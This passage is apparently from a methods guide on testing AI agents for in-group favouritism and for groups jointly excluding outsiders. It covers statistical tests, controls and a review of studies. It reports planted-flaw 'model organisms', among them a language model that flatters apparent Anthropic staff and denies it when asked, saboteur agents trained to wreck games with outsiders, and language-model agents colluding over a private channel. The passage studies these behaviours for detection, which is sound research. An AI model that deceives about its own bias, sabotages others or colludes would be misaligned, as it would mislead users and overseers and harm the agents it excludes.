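Plotting these detection rates against strength gives a curve that starts near the false-positive rate, climbs towards 100%, and passes 80% just above a strength of 0.4. A null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a preference that strong, but the test would miss an agent that picks its own colour 60% of the time in three out of four cases. With 200 trials, it would detect that agent almost 80% of the time. If the curve stays flat even at high strengths, something is wrong with the procedure, perhaps because most trials run out of time or the agents rarely come within range of one another.

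Scripts are quick enough to run thousands of times, but a neural network may show favouritism in ways that a script doesn't. For example, it might attack outsiders only when apples run low. It's therefore worth training some positive controls too, by giving agents a small bonus for each hit on the other group. The size of the bonus is a poor measure of how strong the favouritism is, because a small bonus may change nothing and a large one may make the agents neglect the apples. The experimenter should measure each control's favouritism with a long series of marker swaps, then plot how often the shorter test detects it at each strength. This curve will be rougher than the one for scripts because it rests on fewer agents. If the test detects 16 out of 20 agents at one strength, the 80% detection rate has a margin of about 18 percentage points either way.

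### Agents trained to fail with outsiders

Some existing agents, trained for another purpose, can serve as extreme positive controls. Researchers wanted varied partners for training and testing cooperative agents, so they tried rewarding agents for scoring well with their own kind and badly with others. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, argued that policies that can't work together can't be similar, so incompatibility can be used as a proxy for diversity.

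But an agent can also score badly with outsiders by wrecking the game. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, demonstrated this with a simplified version of the method. Their agents played three-quarters of their training games with themselves for the normal reward and one quarter with a fixed outsider for a reversed reward. After training, the agents scored about 24 out of 25 with themselves and almost zero with the outsider. The researchers then counted "sabotages", meaning cards that an agent played even though the hints it had received showed they were unplayable.

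| Fixed outsider | Score with outsider, simple method | Score with outsider, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, simple method | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers hints about rank | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers hints about colour | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human players | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

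For comparison, Off-Belief agents playing among themselves make about 0.06 such plays per game through mistakes and risky bets. Agents trained with the simple method also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with outsiders they had not met in training. They had evidently learned to react to any partner other than themselves, so they are more useful as controls than agents that had learned to recognise one enemy.

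Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from identifying its partner. At each step, the training program simulates what might happen next. With some probability, it assumes that the outsider made all the earlier moves and will make the next one, and it reverses the reward. Otherwise, it assumes that the agent is playing with a copy of itself. The same history can lead to either reward, so the agent gains nothing by sabotaging the game when the history looks strange.

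The two methods make a good pair of controls. With the rank-hinting outsider, both kinds of agent score close to zero, but one sabotages about forty times as often as the other. A test based on returns would therefore flag both, while a test of how agents treat outsiders should flag only the saboteurs. If the second test also flags the ADVERSITY agents, it is probably mistaking clashing conventions for favouritism.

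The controls also showed that the strict definition of sabotage misses games ruined by agents playing cards they knew nothing about. Agents trained against the colour-hinting outsider ruined games this way because a colour hint seldom proves that a card is unplayable. They have the lowest count in the simple method's column, but they behaved little better than the other agents.

### Later remedies and what they missed

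ADVERSITY relies on hidden information, such as a player's own cards, to make different histories plausible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* addressed games where everything is visible. In its cooking example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, and a partner from the same run picks it up. If the plate stays there, the cook knows that its partner is an outsider and spoils the game. The paper proposes mixed-play, a training method that starts each episode with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switches without warning to ordinary play for the normal reward. An agent that sees the plate ignored may still be about to earn that reward, and could lose it by spoiling the game.

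An experimenter could adjust the strength of the planted favouritism by changing the weight given to mixed-play, but perhaps only coarsely. In a game where two players try to land on the same square of a beam, and stepping off ends the game with a large penalty, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games at a weight of 0 and in none at weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Any intermediate levels of sabotage would have to come from weights between 0 and 0.25. Training the control agents one at a time against frozen outsiders should also help, since *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) warns that training all the incompatible agents at once can be unstable.

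Hiding the partner's identity doesn't always prevent sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) showed why with a game in which each player moves once and both receive the same score.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays row A and column C, while another plays row B and column E. Each team scores 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, its own team loses only 0.1, but the mixed pair of B and D scores −1. Training that strongly rewards low cross-play scores will favour this switch, even though D is worse than C against either row. The players observe nothing before they move, so making familiar and unfamiliar partners look alike can't prevent the switch.

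Lauffer and colleagues instead require each policy to be the best response to some possible partner, which rules out D. Each agent trains only to maximise its own reward, alongside a special partner that tries to steer it towards a policy that fails with the other team. In a small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 both with their own partners and in cross-play. Agents trained with mixed-play scored 220 with their own partners and 2 in cross-play. They had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that an outsider couldn't finish a dish.

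Low cross-play scores in this kitchen can come from clashing habits as well as sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that they must come from sabotage, because the kitchen leaves very little room for different strategies. But when they searched for partners that would expose weaknesses in a fixed agent, they found one that cut its score from 240 to 4.6 in the same kitchen. The fixed agent expected both cooks to circle clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. Each habit is reasonable, but together they left the cooks stuck facing each other. This score is almost the same as the score of 2 under sabotage, so the experimenter has to watch the agents to see which case involves deliberate obstruction.

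Training rewarded all these saboteurs for an outsider's failure, and they pursue it even though doing so greatly lowers their own score. Favouritism that arises without such a reward is likely to be milder, so catching the saboteurs is an easy check. The experimenter still needs weaker controls to find out how mild favouritism can be before the test starts to miss it.

### Planted bias in language models

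Researchers also train language models to have particular flaws, called "model organisms", so that they can test methods for finding those flaws. One in *Did you lie?* (2026) gives uncritically positive feedback to users who appear to work at the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else, but denies this when asked directly. It would make a good positive control for a favouritism test, because comparing its feedback across recipients should reveal the bias, while asking about it should not. The experimenter should first confirm that the model shows the planted behaviour reliably, since the same study had to exclude one model that didn't lie consistently enough.

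How researchers plant a bias can affect how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) installed the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in several ways, and found that the training method strongly affected the results of techniques for examining a model's internal workings. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases. Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the models less than training them to imitate examples. Both studies mostly concern the inside of a model, but the same problem could affect tests of behaviour. If heavy-handed training makes the planted bias too obvious, the test will look more sensitive than it is. An experimenter can check for this by planting the bias in at least two ways and drawing a separate detection curve for each.

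### Controls with no favouritism

As a negative control, the experimenter can train one population in which every agent gets a random colour in each episode, then test it with random colours. Colour is unrelated to the agents' identities, so they have no colour group to favour. They could still be biased towards a colour that stands out against the background, and the control would reveal that too.

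A population of fixed red and blue agents that always trained in even mixtures is closer to the groups under study. The mixing has to cover all of their training, so even the 4:4 setting of Köster and colleagues' experiment doesn't qualify, but the agents they trained only on an evenly mixed server do.

Cross-play matrices need a different negative control, a set of separately trained runs that are compatible with each other. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that rewarding agents for varying their actions during training, then having them always take their most likely action, can greatly improve cross-play between seeds. This may be a way to produce compatible runs. The interaction contrast among them should be close to zero.

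One false alarm doesn't discredit a test. At the 5% level, 20 independent negative controls produce one on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Four or more false alarms would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the experimenter should look for a fault in the test if that many occur.

### Counting training runs

Fifty more probe trials give a better estimate of one frozen agent's bias, but they can't show whether the same training would produce it again. To learn about the training method, the experimenter has to repeat the training and treat each run, rather than each episode, as the unit of replication.

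Suppose that the true share of choices for an agent's own colour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With *R* runs and *E* trials per run, the standard error of the average share is about

√(0.10² / *R* + 0.25 / (*R* × *E*)).

One run with 5,000 trials gives a standard error of 0.10. Ten runs with 50 trials each give 0.039, with a tenth as many trials in total. Nearly all the uncertainty in the first design comes from having only one run, and adding trials would not reduce that part.

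Suppose five independent runs, each containing a red and a blue group, give interaction contrasts of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.79, so the standard error is 0.79 / √5 = 0.35. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is about 1.0 to 3.0. If red and blue agents come from separate runs, five independent contrasts require ten runs.

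When estimating their margins of error, Wolski and colleagues let each seed enter only one pairing per implementation. Pairing every seed with every other would have given more contrasts from the same runs, but it would have counted the same seeds repeatedly. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker. Those three would have taken part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, making three unlucky training runs look like a great deal of evidence.

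The interval from 1.0 to 3.0 also assumes that contrasts are roughly normally distributed across runs, which five values can't confirm. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values. A sign test avoids the assumption by counting only the direction of each contrast. If positive and negative contrasts are equally likely, the chance that five contrasts all have the same sign is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so a two-sided sign test on five runs can't reach the 5% level, however large the contrasts are. Six runs can reach it, because the chance that all six agree is 0.031.

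With six runs, the test needs all six to agree. If the training method produces a positive contrast in 80% of runs, all six will be positive only 26% of the time. With 20 runs, the test needs at least 15 in the same direction, and it will detect this tendency 80% of the time. An experimenter who can do only five or six runs should say which effects the study could have missed.

### Shuffling group labels

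A table of who fires at whom has many cells but few agents. One aggressive agent raises every figure in its row, so a test that treats the cells as independent will overstate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by keeping the table as it is and shuffling the agents' group labels. In the invented example below, each figure is the percentage of encounters in which the row agent fires at the column agent.

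| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | – | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Red 2 | 6 | – | 14 | 12 |
| Blue 1 | 9 | 11 | – | 5 |
| Blue 2 | 20 | 22 | 15 | – |

The average between groups is 13.75% and the average within groups is 7.5%, a difference of 6.25 points. There are only two other ways to split the agents into pairs. Putting Red 1 with Blue 1 gives a difference of −2.4 points, and putting Red 1 with Blue 2 gives −3.9. Blue 2 fires a lot under every split, so its aggression can't explain the larger difference under the real split.

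The real split gives the largest of three differences, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with four agents. Two groups of three allow ten splits and a minimum p-value of 0.1, while two groups of four allow 35 splits and a minimum of 0.029. With larger groups, the experimenter can use a few thousand random shuffles instead of every split. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes the general method, called the quadratic assignment procedure, which shuffles rows and columns together to preserve the network's structure.

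With several runs, the experimenter should shuffle labels separately within each run and average the differences across runs. Even a very low p-value from one run shows only that the grouping matters among those agents.

Shuffling is harder when the experimenter must also adjust for another variable. If blue agents tend to stand closer to red ones, shuffling the labels breaks the link between group and distance as well as the link between group and firing. One remedy is to shuffle only the part of the group variable that distance can't predict, while keeping distance in the statistical model. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, studied this approach for counts, which would include shots fired. In simulated networks of 20 to 100 members, the standard alternative of comparing the result with a normal curve gave false positives in up to 96% of cases.

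Dekker and Krause also recommend including each member's general tendency to send and to receive, which in the orchard means how often an agent fires at anyone and how often others fire at it. With these tendencies in the model, false positives stayed between 3.5% and 7% in all conditions, and the chance of detecting a modest real effect rose from at most 32% to at least 99.9%. Small experiments call for more caution, because older tests of this kind are not guaranteed to be valid in small samples once the regression becomes more general (*Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, 2026).

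### Correcting for many comparisons

A thorough experimenter may measure firing, patch-stripping and partner choice, each for several colours and stages of training. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, impartial agents would produce at least one "significant" result 64% of the time. The same is true of 20 negative controls.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk but detects more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose five measures give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds begin 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two pass and the third fails.

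Correcting for multiple tests makes favouritism harder to detect when there are few runs. With twenty sign tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, each test would need at least ten runs to reach significance, even if every run pointed the same way. It is usually better to choose one main measure in advance and treat the others as exploratory. Another option is a permutation test in which the experimenter calculates every measure on a common scale in each shuffle and records only the largest value. An observed result is then significant if it exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of shuffles. Unlike Bonferroni, this method accounts for measures that rise and fall together, such as shots and knock-outs.

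### Showing that favouritism is absent

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that agents are impartial, because a small or noisy experiment will often give that result even when agents do favour their own group. To support a claim of "no favouritism", the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then tests separately whether the true effect is above minus the margin and below plus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between those two limits.

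Consider two invented experiments with five runs each and a margin of 0.5 points either side of zero.

| | Contrasts | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Experiment 2 | −2.0, −1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.04 | −1.47 to 1.55 |

Neither mean differs significantly from zero, but only Experiment 1 shows that the average effect is smaller than 0.5. The results of Experiment 2 are compatible with no favouritism, substantial favouritism or a preference for outsiders.

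Wolski and colleagues based their finding of no meaningful gap between implementations on nearly identical averages and overlapping confidence intervals, not on an equivalence test. Treating the two averages as independent, which is only roughly right, gives a 90% interval for the gap of about −0.21 to 0.29. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5, about a tenth of the average score, but fail one with a margin of 0.2.

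The margin should reflect how much the outsiders could lose, and the experimenter has to set it before seeing the results. In the orchard, a blue agent loses 2.5% of its episode to each extra knock-out, so an experimenter who considers a 5% loss tolerable would set the margin at two knock-outs per episode. Narrow margins require many trials. Fifty trials are too few to show that one frozen agent's share for its own colour lies between 0.45 and 0.55, because the 90% interval extends about 0.12 either side of the estimate. An agent with no preference would need about 860 trials to have an 80% chance of passing.

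Individual runs can be biased even when their average passes an equivalence test. If half the runs favoured insiders by 0.6 points and half favoured outsiders by 0.6 points, the average over enough runs would pass with a margin of 0.5, even though every run was outside that margin. The experimenter should therefore also report each run's contrast, and test individual runs for equivalence if anyone plans to use the agents they produced.

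## Testing whether a group acts together to exclude outsiders

Exclusionary coordination is joint behaviour by members of a group that keeps outsiders from a resource or benefit. A single agent can favour its own group without doing outsiders much harm, because it can't guard a whole orchard alone, but several agents together might be able to. Most of the tests so far measure how individual agents treat outsiders. Adding up individual biases doesn't show whether a group acts together, because individual bias and coordination can each occur without the other.

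### Exclusion without bias, and bias without exclusion

Unbiased agents can exclude a newcomer through a shared routine. Suppose red agents take turns at each patch. Each agent picks five apples and leaves, and the others shoot any agent that stays longer. They would shoot a red agent for overstaying too, so they don't favour their own colour. But a blue agent that hasn't learned this rule may spend much of the episode in time-out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms which emerge among agents without oversight can lead to "unintended exclusion of non-conforming agents".

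A shared rule can also put a group at a disadvantage when no agent considers group membership. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated agents that decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another agent. A shared rule assigns each agent a reputation based on these decisions. If the rule is biased, agents that consider only reputations can still treat the groups unequally. For example, suppose 90% of agents are red and the rest are blue, partners meet at random, and the rule assigns bad reputations more readily for dealings between the groups. About 90% of blue agents' dealings are with the other group, compared with only about 10% of red agents' dealings. Blue agents will therefore get bad reputations more often, and agents that refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation will refuse them more often.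 *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a related result, in which strong collective biases emerged among language-model agents that appeared unbiased individually.

Biased agents may fail to exclude anyone. If six red agents all chase the same blue agent, they leave the patches open to a second blue agent. Joint action can also be hard to learn. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that standard reinforcement learning agents, each learning independently, failed to form alliances until the researchers gave them a way to make contracts. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found language-model agents that planned in their messages to work against the rest of their team but often didn't act on the plan.

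### What a claim of joint exclusion requires

To claim that a group acts together to exclude outsiders, an experimenter has to show three things. Outsiders must lose something, such as apples or access to a patch. They must lose it because they are outsiders, so that a member with the same skill and conduct would not lose it. And the loss must depend on members acting together, so that what one member does to keep outsiders away depends on what other members are doing.

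A red agent that guards the west door because its partner guards the east door is acting together with that partner, whether or not they exchange messages. Six red agents that each shoot blue agents on sight, whatever the other five are doing, also make blue agents lose because they are outsiders, but the six aren't acting together. Each has the same individual bias, which would remain if the red agents never met.

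### Crossing residents with newcomers

The comparison that separated favouritism from greed also works for a single newcomer joining six residents in the orchard. The residents are either six red agents from run A or a mixed group of six agents of matched skill, each from a different run other than A or B. The newcomer is either a seventh agent from run A, which trained with the red residents, or a stranger from run B. The mixed residents have not trained with each other or with either newcomer, so they have no training partner to favour and no routine they learned together. The table gives the newcomer's average return in an invented example.

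| Residents | Newcomer is a member of run A | Newcomer is a stranger from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 14 | 14 |
| All from run A | 13 | 7 |

Both newcomers earn 14 among the mixed residents, which suggests that they are equally good at the game. The member earns 1 point less among its own group, perhaps because red agents pick a little faster than the mixed residents. The stranger earns 7 points less. Its excess loss is

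(14 − 7) − (14 − 13) = 6.

An excess loss of 6 is evidence that the stranger does badly because of its relation to the group. It is not evidence of joint action, because six red agents acting independently would produce the same figure if each lowered the stranger's score by one point.

### Varying the size of the group

The experimenter then varies how many of the six residents come from run A, fills the other places with mixed residents, and repeats the comparison each time. The table shows the stranger's excess loss in three invented cases, all ending at 6.

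| Residents from run A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds the same harm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One is enough | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Members need one another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In the top row, the stranger's loss grows steadily as red agents are added, as it would if each acted alone. In the middle row, a single red agent shuts the stranger out, for example by guarding the only entrance to a room full of apples. In the bottom row, one or two red agents do no harm but several do a lot of harm, which suggests that they act together.

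Independent action can produce a curve that flattens instead of a straight line. Suppose each red agent blocks 20% of the stranger's attempts to reach an apple, regardless of what the others do. The stranger gets through 80% of the time with one red resident and 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time with six. The first red resident lowers the stranger's success rate by 20 percentage points and the sixth by only about 7, so exclusion rises quickly at first and then levels off. A curve that steepens is therefore stronger evidence of joint action than it would be if independent action always gave a straight line.

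But the map can also produce a steepening curve, so the curve alone doesn't prove that the group acts together. If the orchard has six patches and each red agent guards one alone, the stranger can move to an unguarded patch until there are none left. It therefore loses little until the last red agent arrives, then loses nearly everything. As with a lone visitor, the experimenter can compare one red resident with six. If each of the six blocks the stranger as often per encounter as a single resident does, and from the same position, the exclusion is the sum of separate habits.

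A more direct check is to interfere with one member and watch another. In the orchard with two entrances, the experimenter freezes the agent at the east door and records what the agent at the west door does. If the west guard moves to cover the east door, or stops guarding, its behaviour depends on its partner. Repeating the trial with a mixed resident at the east door shows whether it matters that the partner belongs to run A.

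Perolat and colleagues drew similar curves, known as Schelling diagrams, for their orchard by varying how many agents used the beam. Late in training, agents that used it (shooters) earned more than non-shooters, whatever the mix. The average return across all agents was highest with seven non-shooters. When there were more than five non-shooters, converting another shooter raised the remaining shooters' returns and lowered the non-shooters' returns. The diagrams show who gains and loses as a faction grows. They compare agents by what they do rather than by the group they come from, so on their own they can't show that outsiders lose because they are outsiders.

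### When the stranger doesn't know the routine

The stranger in the example may earn only 7 because it doesn't know that red agents take turns. This would be another case of convention mismatch, here between one stranger and a whole group. A group-size curve doesn't rule out this explanation, since breaking a routine may lower the stranger's earnings more when more residents follow it.

A newcomer that doesn't know the local rules can do much worse than one that does. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into simulated places such as a café or a clothes shop, where the other agents follow scripts and a hidden, arbitrary rule applies, such as which way to walk round the room or what shape a queue should take. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule by watching the others and the red cross that appears on anyone who breaks it. It then has to complete new tasks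 without a violation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Most of the rules apply to every group alike, so nearly all of the difference between those two scores must come from ignorance of the rule and not from hostile residents.

To separate ignorance from exclusion in the orchard, the experimenter can replace the newcomer with a fixed script that never fires. One version leaves a patch after five apples, as red agents do, and the other stays. The experimenter shows each version to the residents as red in half the episodes and as blue in the rest, which amounts to a marker swap. The table gives the newcomer's return in two invented cases.

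| Scripted newcomer | Routine matters most | Marker matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns, looks red | 13 | 13 |
| Takes turns, looks blue | 12 | 8 |
| Ignores turns, looks red | 8 | 12 |
| Ignores turns, looks blue | 7 | 7 |

The top and bottom rows match the original member and stranger, and their scores differ by 6 points in both cases. In the "routine" case, ignoring turns lowers the score by 5 points and looking blue lowers it by 1. The residents punish a red newcomer for overstaying almost as much as a blue one, so they are mainly enforcing a rule. In the "marker" case, ignoring turns lowers the score by 1 point and looking blue lowers it by 5, so a blue newcomer would gain little by learning the rule.

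The script needs simple rules, because a recording of a member's moves soon falls out of step with residents that respond differently. The scripted moves may still look odd to the residents, but they look equally odd in both colours, so they shouldn't create a difference between red and blue unless the residents react to odd behaviour only in outsiders. If the experimenter can't work out the routine, an ordinary member shown in blue can serve as a newcomer that knows it.

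### Recording joint blocking

The newcomer's return doesn't show how the residents kept it from the apples, so the experimenter should also record knock-outs and blocking. The experimenter can define blocking as a resident moving into the newcomer's path while the newcomer is heading for an apple. *TerraLingua* (2026), which analyses a simulated world of language-model agents, defines group versions of these behaviours. A "coordinated attack" is several agents targeting the same victim at nearly the same time, and "collective territoriality" is several agents defending or patrolling the same zone.

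Agents that ignore one another will sometimes meet these definitions by chance. Suppose each of six red residents independently blocks the newcomer in 10% of ten-step periods. The chance that at least two of them do so in the same period is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.11.

So about one period in nine would appear to contain a coordinated attack. The experimenter needs to show that joint blocking happens more often than this.

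Even then, the residents may be responding to the same thing and not to one another. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperating agents gathered in clusters that could easily be mistaken for teams, but each agent had learned to move towards richer patches. Where cooperators and defectors had learned together, the clusters disappeared when the researchers replayed the learned rules without this preference. Red agents could likewise converge on a newcomer because it is standing beside the best patch. The scripted newcomer helps test this explanation because it tries to follow the same route in both colours. If joint blocking is much more common when the newcomer looks blue, the position of the apples is unlikely to be the reason.

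Knock-outs alone are weak evidence that a group is excluding outsiders. In the two-player apple game of *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), aggressive players typically took turns knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with the apples. A log of that game would contain many knock-outs even though neither player was permanently excluded. The paper also predicts that conflict is less likely when apples are plentiful, so a test with plentiful apples might miss exclusion that would appear if they were scarce.

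### Giving the newcomer time to adapt

A newcomer that merely lacks the group's routine should improve as it learns. If the newcomer has a memory, the experimenter can compare its returns early and late in a long episode. If it doesn't, the experimenter can continue training it while keeping the residents frozen.

A newcomer's failure to improve isn't enough to show that a group is excluding it, because a group's rules are hard to learn. In NormGym, the stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 of the 200 steps. They learned mainly from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and hardly at all from watching others obey the rule. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents mustn't come near members of another group. It held to this for 56 steps, despite seeing 173 such moves go unpunished, and revised it only after being penalised itself.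 A newcomer that makes this kind of mistake could keep itself out of places where nobody would have stopped it.

It is therefore better to train two copies of the same stranger, one that looks red to the residents and one that looks blue. If the red copy catches up with the members and the blue copy doesn't, ignorance can't easily explain the difference. The experimenter should check how many apples each copy picks as well as how often the residents shoot it, because a fall in knock-outs may mean either that the residents have accepted the newcomer or that it has learned to stay away.

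### Published cases of exclusion and team formation

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) provides the clearest early example of learned team formation. In a game called Oasis, three agents earn reward for each step they stay alive, but there is only enough food for two. Agents can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns at the edge of the area 100 steps later. In each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random groups whose members shared random amounts of reward, and gave each agent only a noisy indication of who shared with whom. The agents shared no reward in the tests.

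Agents trained selfishly each accounted for roughly a third of the deaths. Among agents trained with Baker's method, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third from the food. This is plausible, but the deaths alone don't establish that the two worked together. An agent that dies once has to return from the edge, and if the other two have each settled beside the food by then, they could drive it off separately. None of the agents was an outsider in the sense used here either, because all three started the episode on equal terms.

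Baker also trained agents in fixed teams of two against one. These pairs consistently controlled the food and earned more than the agents that had to form their own teams. Such pairs would make a good positive control for a test of joint exclusion.

In Baker's other team game, Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, while the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams, but agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode. Five agents can't all pair up, so at least one is left out even if the others aren't trying to exclude it.

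Agents can also exclude others because of how they behave. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents learned both how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and whom to play with. They chose partners that mainly cooperated and avoided those that mainly exploited others, so the exploiters played only with partners they had picked themselves. The agents would presumably have avoided an exploiter even if it came from their own training group.

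Two recent papers describe "tribes" of language-model agents competing for a scarce resource, but the term overstates how close this is to coordinated exclusion. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 games in which three or four agents each decided every round whether to request a unit of a limited supply. They sorted the 154 agents from all the games into three behavioural types, including "aggressive" and "conservative". The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know who the others were, so they couldn't favour members of their own type.

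In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven small language models in a similar game. An added program assigned the models to tribes based on their behaviour and shared performance. They usually split into two tribes of three and one loner. Johnson acknowledges that such groups may not form without the added program.

The successful tribe did not monopolise the resource either. When only one agent could use it at a time, agents in this tribe won 84.2% of rounds, but too many agents requested the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Under the rules, the agents that hold back win an overloaded round. Agents could have won by using the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds, so those in the successful tribe must have won at least 75% of rounds by staying away from it.

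Nakamura and colleagues come closest to testing joint action. They gave language-model agents a shared task, such as allocating software jobs, and let two of them talk on a private channel. They measured "coalition advantage", the other agents' average regret minus the pair's, and compared it with a control in which all agents used one public channel. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same.

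With no instruction to collude, the private channel increased coalition advantage in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence by itself, because at least 11 increases would occur about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. Adding a second channel that everyone can read would help separate the two.

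If red agents guard every patch so well that a blue agent cannot get an apple whatever it does, the blue agent's regret is zero. Coalition advantage would therefore miss the most complete form of exclusion from a shared resource, but a comparison with mixed residents would detect it.

The table lists which parts of the claim each study tested.

| Study | Did some agents lose out? | Did the loss depend on an existing group? | Did it depend on acting together? |
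|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Yes | No groups | No, one guard was enough |
| Baker, Oasis | Yes | No groups at the start | Suggested but not isolated |
| *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information* | Yes, exploiters | No, it followed conduct | Not tested |
| Smit and Santos | Yes, under some rules | Yes | No, each agent decided alone |
| Mori and Johnson | Not by group | Agents couldn't see groups | Not tested |
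| Johnson | Yes, in rounds won | Added program formed the groups | Added program linked members |
| Nakamura and colleagues | In some models | Yes, an assigned pair | Partly, by adding a private channel |

None of these studies mixed residents with newcomers, so none shows that a training group learns to act together to keep strangers from a shared resource. Games that require agents to exclude someone can't show this either. In a voting game by Del Giudice and colleagues, every agent must name another for removal in each round, and the agents win only if few enough remain. The votes could show whether agents target outsiders, but not whether they would remove anyone if the rules didn't require it.

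### Intent, unfamiliar groups and further learning

Even a strong result doesn't show that the agents intend to exclude anyone. Two red agents may guard two doors because each learned in training that guarding one door earned reward while the other agent guarded the other. Nakamura and colleagues also infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent. Messages aren't enough to establish intent either, since the agents in that study sometimes planned to collude without doing so and sometimes gained an advantage without discussing it.

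An experimenter can at least test how flexible the behaviour is by opening a third door that was absent in training. If a red agent moves to close it when a stranger approaches, but not when a member does, the group is doing more than taking up fixed positions. If no agent moves, the group may have learned only those positions, or the new map may have disrupted its behaviour.

The results also apply only to the kinds of outsider tested. Suppose the residents exclude none of ten stranger groups, drawn at random from runs of the same training method. With 95% confidence, the share of such groups that they would exclude is below about 26%, because if it were higher, the chance of seeing no exclusions in ten groups would be less than 5%. Ruling out a share above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 groups with no exclusions. Neither figure applies to agents trained by another method, or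 to people.

Agents that keep learning may start to exclude outsiders after passing the test. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, agents grew more peaceful for about the first 900 training episodes, so a test at episode 800 would have found little sign of the shooting that came later. Exclusion can also fade. On one map with walled regions, the first agent to keep others out eventually lost its advantage, but on a map where one region was richer than the rest, the first agent to do so kept its advantage.

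Language-model agents can change without any training. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, five scripted rounds in which members of an agent's own group turned on it were enough to reverse its stated attachment to the group. Having the other members publicly reprimand the culprits helped restore that attachment. An agent that helps exclude outsiders may therefore stop after its own group mistreats it, and one that doesn't may start after seeing its group exclude them. If the agents will keep learning or accumulating a history in use, the experimenter should repeat the test at intervals on the current agents.
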